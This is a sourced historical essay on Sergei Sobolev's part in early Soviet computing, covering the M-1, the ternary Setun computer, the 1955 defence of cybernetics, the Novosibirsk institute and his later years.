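Sobolev's first electronic computer was the M-1. Isaak Bruk's laboratory built it in 1950–51 at the Academy's Energy Institute, whose director, Krzhizhanovsky, had chaired the Luzin commission. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Automatic Digital Computer M-1*, the machine had 730 vacuum tubes, occupied nine square metres, could store 512 numbers and carried out about 20 additions a second.

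According to Prokhorov, Sobolev began working with Bruk's team early in 1951 and influenced the design of the machine's instructions. Most designers of the time wanted each instruction to contain three addresses: two for the numbers to be combined and one for the result. Yuri Shreider, a young mathematician on the team, noticed that the result of one step was often an input to the next. The machine could therefore write the result over one of the two original numbers, which made the third address unnecessary. Prokhorov says that Sobolev strongly supported this proposal.

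The two-address scheme mattered because each of the M-1's memory cells held only 25 binary digits. It takes nine digits to specify one of 512 cells, so three addresses would need 27, too many for a single cell. Two addresses need 18, which leaves seven for the operation itself. Prokhorov says that the shorter instructions made it possible to address more memory, and so to program calculations with matrices, or tables of numbers. He later calls the scheme "the idea of Sobolev", which contradicts his own account. The Computer Museum credits it to Shreider alone. Bruk's team went back to three addresses in its next machine, the M-2.

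Between October and December 1951, Sobolev wrote and ran test problems on the M-1. His programs saved intermediate results so that a calculation could resume after a breakdown instead of starting again. In early 1952, he used the machine for calculations with large matrices that arose in uranium enrichment. Prokhorov calls this the first use of an electronic computer for complex scientific calculation in the USSR.

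"Large" is relative here, since 512 cells can hold a matrix of at most 22 rows and 22 columns, even with no room left for a program. Inverting a 20-by-20 matrix takes roughly 8,000 multiplications and as many additions, so at 20 operations a second the arithmetic alone would take more than 13 minutes. This was slow for a computer, but far faster than three people with desk calculators. The long running time explains why Sobolev wanted to be able to restart a program in the middle.

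The Computer Museum confirms part of Prokhorov's account, naming Sobolev as the M-1's first user and saying that he worked on matrices for nuclear physics. It is less certain when the machine entered service. Prokhorov gives 15 December 1951. Krayneva and Shilov (2024), in *On the Creation of the First Computers in the USSR*, a reply to a later article of his, point out that on that day Krzhizhanovsky only approved a report describing the machine. Its builders remembered regular use beginning in January 1952, while Bruk gave the date as that spring. Alexandridi and Rogachov (2011), two of the builders, write in *Automatic Digital Computer M-1 of the I.S. Brook Laboratory* that it was running experimentally by the end of 1951. Sobolev could have done his tests and matrix calculations on any of these datings, though the matrix work may have fallen in the trial period.

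Prokhorov goes further and says it would be no great exaggeration to call Sobolev the first professional programmer in the USSR. No other source supports this, and Krayneva and Shilov argue against any such claim of priority. Kantorovich had already taught a course in Leningrad in 1950 on programming an imaginary machine. In the autumn of 1951, S. G. Krein and S. A. Avramenko wrote the first test problem for the MESM, the computer that Sergei Lebedev was building in Kiev, and checked the answer by hand in binary. Shreider was learning to program the M-1 alongside its builders.

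Krayneva and Shilov add that Sobolev published nothing on the theory of programming, so they rightly see no grounds for calling him the founder of a Soviet school in the subject. Prokhorov's better point is that Sobolev, unlike most senior scientists, had programmed a machine himself, which helped him judge what computers could do.

Prokhorov writes that in the second half of 1951, at Sobolev's urging, LIPAN, the future Institute of Atomic Energy, began to design its own computer, the CEM. The CEM started work in 1953, and the CEM-2, about ten times faster, replaced it in 1955. The institute also used Bruk's M-2, which ran around the clock from 1953 at about 2,000 operations a second. According to the museum's page on *The Fast Universal Digital Computer M-2*, the only other types of Soviet machine that could handle complicated problems in 1953 were the BESM and the Strela.

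### The Moscow University chair

In 1952 Sobolev became head of the chair of computational mathematics, founded in 1949, in Moscow University's faculty of mechanics and mathematics. *The department of computer mathematics at Moscow State University*, a note in the *Communications of the ACM*, gives both dates. The university's own history of its computing faculty gives the same dates and adds that another professor ran the chair before him and that its first students graduated in 1950. Krayneva and Shilov mention the founding and Sobolev's leadership in one sentence, which could give the impression that he was there from the beginning. Tikhonov, a member of his closed seminar, succeeded him in 1960.

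V. I. Lebedev, who attended Sobolev's lectures on the equations of mathematical physics in 1951 and later worked at the Kurchatov Institute, recalled that the students knew Sobolev was a famous mathematician but had no idea of his atomic work. He also remembered Sobolev talking so fast that students passed him notes asking him to slow down, which he would do for about ten minutes.

Sobolev added practical training to the chair's lectures. The country had only two electronic computers in 1952, the M-1 and the MESM, so students practised on electric desk calculators made by the German firms Mercedes and Rheinmetall. Even these were hard to obtain. The university's new main building opened in 1953 with better equipment. A film of the period, which Mathematical Etudes presents in *vintage computers*, shows a keyboard calculator, a tabulator that printed its results, and a machine that solved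 systems of differential equations and drew the solutions on a screen.

Sobolev's most important appointment was Alexei Lyapunov, later his co-author on the 1955 cybernetics article. While teaching a course called "Principles of Programming" in 1952–53, Lyapunov travelled to Feofaniya, outside Kiev, to study the MESM computer. He noticed that programs consisted of a few kinds of step, such as doing arithmetic or testing a condition, and that he could write the structure of a whole program as a line of symbols for these steps. A programmer could then plan a calculation before writing out every machine instruction.

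In 1954 this idea became the basis of the first Soviet "programming programs", which automatically translated such plans into instructions. Lyapunov could not publish it until 1958, because he too was working for the atomic project. The theory was Lyapunov's, but Sobolev had recognized him as the right person to teach programming when very few people in the country knew anything about it.

The chair trained about 150 specialists between 1950 and 1956, and another 700 or so in the following eleven years. Computers remained scarce for most of Sobolev's time there. At first the staff of the university's computing centre had to use Bruk's M-2. They got their own large computer, a Strela, only in December 1956, and by then Sobolev had started a project for a much smaller one.

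### Setun

Sobolev originally meant to bring the M-2 to the university. In *Nikolay Petrovich Brusentsov*, Nitusov explains why the plan failed, drawing on the memories of Brusentsov, a young engineer whom Sobolev had sent to Bruk's laboratory to learn about the machine. Bruk had agreed to hand it over, but he changed his mind after Sobolev offended him by voting for a different candidate in an Academy election. Sobolev then decided that the university should build its own computer. This is one side's account of the quarrel, and Sobolev also had a practical reason for building a new machine, since universities and research laboratories needed something cheaper and easier to run than the big computers.

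He organized a seminar on the problem, with people from the university, the Institute of Atomic Energy and other institutes. At a meeting in April 1956, the seminar set the task of designing a small, cheap and reliable computer. Its regular members included the programmer Mikhail Shura-Bura and the mathematicians Konstantin Semendyaev and I. S. Berezin. Nitusov says that Brusentsov and his colleague E. A. Zhogolev were "busy inventing" while the senior members criticized their inventions.

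The project became Setun, named after a small river near the university. *Development of ternary computers at Moscow State University*, by Brusentsov, Maslov and colleagues, explains that the team built the circuits from tiny magnetic cores and semiconductor diodes because vacuum tubes were unreliable and they could not get transistors. Sobolev had arranged for Brusentsov to train in the secretive laboratory of Lev Gutenmakher, who was developing a computer based on magnetic amplifiers. Brusentsov found that elements of this kind worked well with three states instead of the usual two, and that a three-state design needed less equipment and power.

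Setun's digits were therefore −1, 0 and +1, and each place in a number was worth three times the place to its right. Five, for example, is +1, −1, −1, because 9 − 3 − 1 = 5. Reversing every sign gives −1, +1, +1, which is minus five, so the machine needed no separate way to mark negative numbers. Replacing the last digit with zero rounded a number to the nearest multiple of three, so five became 9 − 3 = 6. In ordinary binary or decimal notation, cutting off digits does not always give the nearest value. The three digit values could also represent the outcomes of a comparison, which are less, equal and greater.

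Sobolev started the Setun project, defined its purpose, ran the seminar and used his influence to get Brusentsov training and support. Brusentsov devised the machine's three-valued design and led the small team that built it. Sobolev approved the design after Brusentsov had built a working adder. Moscow State University credits Setun to Brusentsov's laboratory, which the university set up within Sobolev's department in 1958.

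The first Setun was ready in December 1958, when Sobolev was already directing his institute in Novosibirsk. Its designers say it worked at once without debugging. Nitusov mentions ten days of tests and minor improvements, which is more believable and still quick. The machine passed its official trials in April 1960, and a factory in Kazan began producing it.

Sources differ slightly on how many machines were made and when. Prokhorov counts 46 between 1962 and 1965, while Alvarez and Vladimirova (2014), in *Software for a Small Computer "Setun"*, date the start of production to 1961. Brusentsov and his colleagues give a total of 50 including prototypes, which is consistent with Prokhorov's 46 if four were prototypes. They say the factory made 10 to 15 a year. Nitusov's figure of 15 to 20 a year is too high for either total, unless production lasted only about three years. Thirty machines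 went to universities and colleges, the users Sobolev had in mind, and the rest to research laboratories and factories.

Brusentsov and his colleagues blame the small numbers on officials who disliked an unplanned university invention. Nitusov says the factory had little interest in a computer that sold so cheaply. Both explanations come from the designers' side, but they are compatible, since Soviet factories had to fulfil plans and an inexpensive product could make that harder. Production stopped in 1965 with orders still unfilled. Setun's replacement, a binary computer with the same performance, cost more than two and a half times as much.

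## How did he defend cybernetics, and what did he build in Novosibirsk?

While Sobolev was writing programs for the M-1, Soviet newspapers were denouncing cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had named the subject in 1948. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) follows the campaign from 1950, when the journalist Boris Agapov mocked Wiener as an old, fleshy man who smoked cigars. Research libraries then withdrew Wiener's book from general use. In 1953 the journal *Voprosy filosofii* ("Questions of Philosophy") printed "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?", signed "Materialist". In 1954 a philosophical dictionary called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience".

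The campaign did not stop the military from building computers. Gerovitch shows that the critics praised computers as calculators and objected only to comparing them with brains or applying them to biology and society. Soviet computer specialists protected their work by agreeing, but this also confined computing to arithmetic. In a secret report of 1952, Keldysh and the computer designer Sergei Lebedev called such comparisons "totally absurd". Editors replaced "information" with "data" and "memory" with "storage".

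In 1955 Sobolev, Lyapunov and Anatoly Kitov, an army officer who ran the Ministry of Defence's first computing centre, defended cybernetics in an article called "The Main Features of Cybernetics". It appeared in *Voprosy filosofii*, the journal that had printed the attack by "Materialist" two years earlier.

### The 1955 article

The first of the article's three parts, which Flores (2022), in *Soviet Cybernetics*, published in English, presents information as a quantity that science can measure. If a source can send *n* equally likely messages, each message carries log₂ *n* units, now called bits. If the messages have different probabilities *P*ₖ, the average is

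*H* = −Σ *P*ₖ log₂ *P*ₖ

A fair coin toss therefore gives one bit. A toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives only about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess.

The three men compared this idea to energy, which had given physicists a single view of nature and rid them of false theories such as phlogiston. They also distinguished it from energy. A telephone call can stop a factory or wish someone a happy holiday, and the energy it uses has nothing to do with the effect. In any controlled system, weak signals direct much larger flows of energy, and other signals report back on the result. They found this loop of control and feedback both in automatic regulators and in a person moving an arm.

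The second part compares computers with the nervous system. A computer works through a long chain of yes-or-no choices, using relays that are either on or off. A neuron is likewise either resting or active. It fires when enough of its incoming connections are active at almost the same moment, and then cannot fire again for a short time. A neuron with two inputs acts as a logical "and" if it needs both to be active, and as an "or" if one is enough. The article, at least in translation, says that these two operations can produce every logical function. This is a slip, because no combination of them gives "not", but the inhibitory connections that the article also describes can supply it.

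Sobolev and his co-authors called this picture of the neuron very simplified, and they listed differences between brains and machines. A brain keeps working when single cells fail, whereas one bad contact among hundreds of thousands can disable a computer. Unlike a brain, a computer can start a new task with its memory wiped clean. They also thought no machine would ever fully match the brain's creativity or endless capacity to develop itself. They saw computers as tools for thinking and wrote that machines "certainly never will replace the human brain", just as an excavator does not replace hands.

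These limits were less strict than they sound. The same passage predicts that machines will carry out increasingly complex human thought processes and calls their prospects as tools boundless. It also proposes using them to model simple thought, so that physiologists, who had only been able to observe the brain, could experiment on the model. The reassurance about tools made it easier to print a comparison that Keldysh and Lebedev had dismissed three years earlier.

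The third part describes uses for computers. A computer in a control system could calculate several possible futures, choose the best and adjust the system accordingly. Computers could also translate languages, plan rail traffic, run automatic factories and aim an aircraft's guns. The article twice stresses the economic and military importance of such machines.

It ends by answering critics of cybernetics, often in their own terms. They had accused Wiener of wanting to replace workers with machines and to explain society through cybernetics. The article replies that Wiener had warned of the harm automation would do under capitalism, had wanted a society that valued human life for itself, and had doubted that cybernetics could explain much about society. It also suggests that foreign reactionaries might have deliberately spread an idealist version of cybernetics to mislead Soviet scientists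 and slow them down, which would mean that the Soviet philosophers who had denounced cybernetics had been deceived.

The article was less straightforward about Wiener's remark that information is neither matter nor energy, and that no materialism which denied this could survive. Critics called cybernetics idealist partly because it treated information as non-material. Sobolev and his co-authors boldly quoted the remark, but explained it as the much safer claim that a computer's ability to "think" comes from the program people put into it.

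### Who wrote it?

In a short biography of Kitov that Flores prints with the article, Yury Revich says that Kitov wrote the article long before publication, that Lyapunov helped to finish it, and that the two then invited Sobolev to sign it to give it more authority. Kitov had read Wiener's book in 1951 in the closed library of a computer design bureau, and from 1953 he and Lyapunov lectured on cybernetics at leading institutes. Prokhorov, who champions Sobolev, says instead that the three men wrote the article together as a reply to "Materialist" and submitted it in 1953, but that the journal held it back for two years, until after Stalin's death.

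Prokhorov's account cannot be quite right. Stalin died in March 1953, before the journal printed the attack that the three men were supposedly answering. In their article, they also cite a magazine piece from 1955 and thank audiences at several institutes for discussing their lectures. The Czech translation, *Základní rysy kybernetiky* (1956), has the same citation and thanks, so a modern editor did not add them. One of the institutes was the Energy Institute, where Lyapunov gave such a lecture in June 1954. The three may have submitted an earlier version in 1953, but the printed article was at least partly newer.

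This evidence fits Revich's account of an early draft that others revised, though Revich is as partial to Kitov as Prokhorov is to Sobolev. The order of the names also fits that account. Sobolev would come last in the Russian alphabet, but the article lists him first and the other two after him in alphabetical order. This suggests that his rank mattered, though it does not show how much he wrote. Guri Marchuk, a mathematician who later became president of the Academy, credits all three men in his tribute to Kitov, *Role of Anatoliy Ivanovich Kitov in Development of Electronic Computers*. He says that the article had a decisive effect on academic opinion, but he does not settle how much each man wrote.

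Kitov most likely wrote the first draft and Lyapunov reworked it, while Sobolev's share of the text is unknown. His signature still mattered a great deal, because critics would have found a full academician and Hero of Socialist Labour much harder to attack for spreading American ideas than a 35-year-old officer.

### Genetics and thinking machines

Sobolev and Lyapunov went further in October 1958, when they presented a joint report at an all-Union conference of scientists and philosophers on the philosophical problems of natural science. In his closing speech, which Kutateladze quotes, Sobolev said that cybernetics studies facts, and that facts are "neither materialistic nor idealistic". He said nobody could call one atomic bomb or particle accelerator materialist and another idealist.

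The 1955 article had defended cybernetics by calling it deeply materialist, but by 1958 Sobolev was denying that philosophers could classify scientific results in this way. The bomb was a good example because, according to Gerovitch, physicists had reportedly prevented an ideological purge of their subject in 1949 by pointing out that nuclear weapons depended on relativity and quantum mechanics.

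Biology had no such protection. In 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who taught that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during life, had defeated the Soviet geneticists with Stalin's help. Ten years later he still had Khrushchev's support. Kutateladze says that Sobolev sharply criticized Lysenko's doctrine at the conference.

Sobolev and Lyapunov set out the argument in an article published in *Voprosy filosofii* the same year and translated into Czech as *Kybernetika a přírodověda* (1959). Without naming Lysenko, they started from the idea that parents pass information to their offspring. For useful acquired characteristics to be inherited, information about the changed body must reach the reproductive cells. Nobody knew of a channel for this, and they added that no follower of Lamarck, the French naturalist associated with this view of heredity, had even tried to find one.

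Sobolev and Lyapunov explained that classical genetics did have a channel for hereditary information in the nucleic acid molecules of the chromosomes, which carry it in discrete form. The structure of these molecules determines which proteins a cell makes, and cells copy the molecules as the organism grows, so a molecular difference can become visible in a whole animal. They compared the information in one such molecule to that in a thick book. This argument was effective because it turned an ideological quarrel into a question that Lysenko's supporters could answer only by finding the channel missing from their own theory.

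The article also revised the 1955 article's limits on machine thought. Sobolev and Lyapunov still refused to equate minds with machines, but they now also refused to set a sharp boundary between what machines could do and what only people could. They drew an analogy with a straight line. For any point on the line, some segment starting at zero will reach it, but no segment covers the whole line. In the same way, they thought, people could hand any particular mental act over to a machine, but could hardly build a machine that took over all of them.

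In 1955 Sobolev had treated creativity as permanently and exclusively human. In their 1958 article, he and Lyapunov claimed only that people are better "today" at forming new concepts and discovering unexpected regularities. They also considered problems that no single procedure can solve in every case. The Soviet mathematician Pyotr Novikov had recently proved that the word problem for groups is one of these. People can still solve special cases, but Sobolev and Lyapunov did not accept this as proof of a basic difference between people and machines, since a powerful machine might also find such cases by trial and error.

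They also described machines that could learn part of their own task. They reported that American engineers had connected a computer to a blast furnace run by a skilled crew. The program lacked certain values, which the computer worked out by monitoring the furnace and the crew, and after a few months it ran the furnace alone. They thought a computer that learned from several crews might do better than one that learned from a single crew.

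Kirtchik's history *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* argues that supporters and critics of cybernetics came to agree that computers were tools for thinking and could not think themselves. The 1955 article fits this description well, but the 1958 article fits it less well because Sobolev and Lyapunov left open whether brains and machines differed in kind or only in degree. They said that cybernetics would have to settle this with more evidence, and that testing what machines could do was more useful than setting limits in advance.

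Sobolev also supported Kantorovich's work on mathematical economics. Kantorovich had found ways to plan production to get the most from limited machines and materials. His calculations also gave each scarce resource a value equal to the extra output that one more unit would allow. This was awkward for Soviet economists, whose official theory derived value from labour. Prokhorov compares Sobolev's support to his defence of cybernetics a decade earlier, but does not say what Sobolev did for Kantorovich. The clearest evidence of his support is that Kantorovich worked at the institute Sobolev was directing by then.

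### The institute in Novosibirsk

Sobolev planned the new scientific centre in Siberia with Lavrentyev and Sergei Khristianovich, a specialist in mechanics. The government approved their proposal on 18 May 1957, according to Victor Alexandrov's *Sobolev Institute of Mathematics Celebrates its Fiftieth Anniversary* (2007). It helped that Khrushchev, by then the Party leader, had long been Lavrentyev's political patron. Lavrentyev became head of the Siberian Division. Over the next five to ten years, 24 research institutes, a university and housing went up in a pine forest beside a reservoir near Novosibirsk. Kutateladze calls Lavrentyev the soul and engine of the project, Khristianovich its builder and Sobolev its face.

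Sobolev's Institute of Mathematics opened in 1957. The plan was to invite leading mathematicians from Moscow and Leningrad who would bring their students, so that whole groups could start work at once. Anatoly Maltsev founded a Siberian school of algebra and logic in this way. The geometer Aleksandr Alexandrov also came. He had argued in the early 1950s that the content of a mathematical theory does not depend on the society that produced it, a milder version of Sobolev's 1958 claim.

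Lyapunov moved to Novosibirsk in early 1962 and set up a department of cybernetics in the institute. He had studied under Luzin, whom Sobolev had proposed excluding from the Academy in 1936. *Aleksey Andreevich Lyapunov* (Lyapunova, Fedotov and Fet, 2011), a centenary volume, says that the centre of Soviet cybernetics moved to Siberia with him. Such books tend to overstate their subject's importance, but he did attract talented pupils from all over the country, partly through a boarding school for physics and mathematics that he helped to found.

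Sobolev headed the university's department of differential equations from 1960 to 1977 and continued his work on cubature formulas. In 1963 he organized a Soviet–American symposium on differential equations in Akademgorodok, when few Soviet mathematicians could travel abroad to meet American colleagues. He edited the *Siberian Mathematical Journal* from 1967 to 1986. The institute he founded also expanded beyond his subjects. The algebraist Efim Zelmanov, who began his career there, won a Fields Medal in 1994. By 2007 the institute had 282 research staff.

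Sobolev lost control of the main computing work in Akademgorodok in 1964, when the Siberian Division's computing centre, which had begun inside his institute, became a separate institution under Marchuk. Marchuk had made his name with calculations for nuclear reactors. The programming department, led by Andrei Ershov, went with the centre, while Sobolev's institute kept its mathematicians and Lyapunov's cybernetics. Kutateladze lists a "loss" to Marchuk among Sobolev's defeats, beside his contribution to computing, and presumably means the centre's separation.

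### The Maya script

One of the institute's computer projects damaged Sobolev's reputation. In the early 1960s a group there tried to decipher ancient Maya writing by computer. Researchers first catalogued the signs and coded the texts so the machine could process them. Supporters soon announced that the first results were close to those the Soviet linguist Yuri Knorozov had reached by hand several years earlier.

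This was weak support for a decipherment by computer. Where the machine's readings matched Knorozov's, they confirmed what he already had, and the match could not show that its other readings were correct. Sobolev nevertheless promoted the work at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Stockholm in 1962 (Kutateladze gives the year as 1961). Kutateladze calls the decipherment pseudoscience and says that Sobolev fell victim to the people behind it, harming his own image and the authority of Soviet mathematics. The project would have appealed to Sobolev, who had written that a machine could take over any particular mental task, but that claim concerned what was possible in principle and gave no reason to believe this result.

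### Retirement

Sobolev directed the institute for more than a quarter of a century. Kutateladze writes that in 1983 the chemist Valentin Koptyug, then head of the Siberian Division, demanded his retirement "in most indecent form". Sobolev was deeply offended but signed the letter. Other accounts put his departure in 1984. Victor Alexandrov says that Lavrentyev's son, the mathematician Mikhail M. Lavrentyev, was named Sobolev's successor in 1986.

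Kutateladze takes Sobolev's side and does not give Koptyug's reasons. Sobolev turned 75 in October 1983, so his age may have been one reason, but it would not explain the manner Kutateladze describes. Sobolev went back to Moscow and, according to Kutateladze, never returned to Akademgorodok. Hardly any of his Siberian colleagues visited him.
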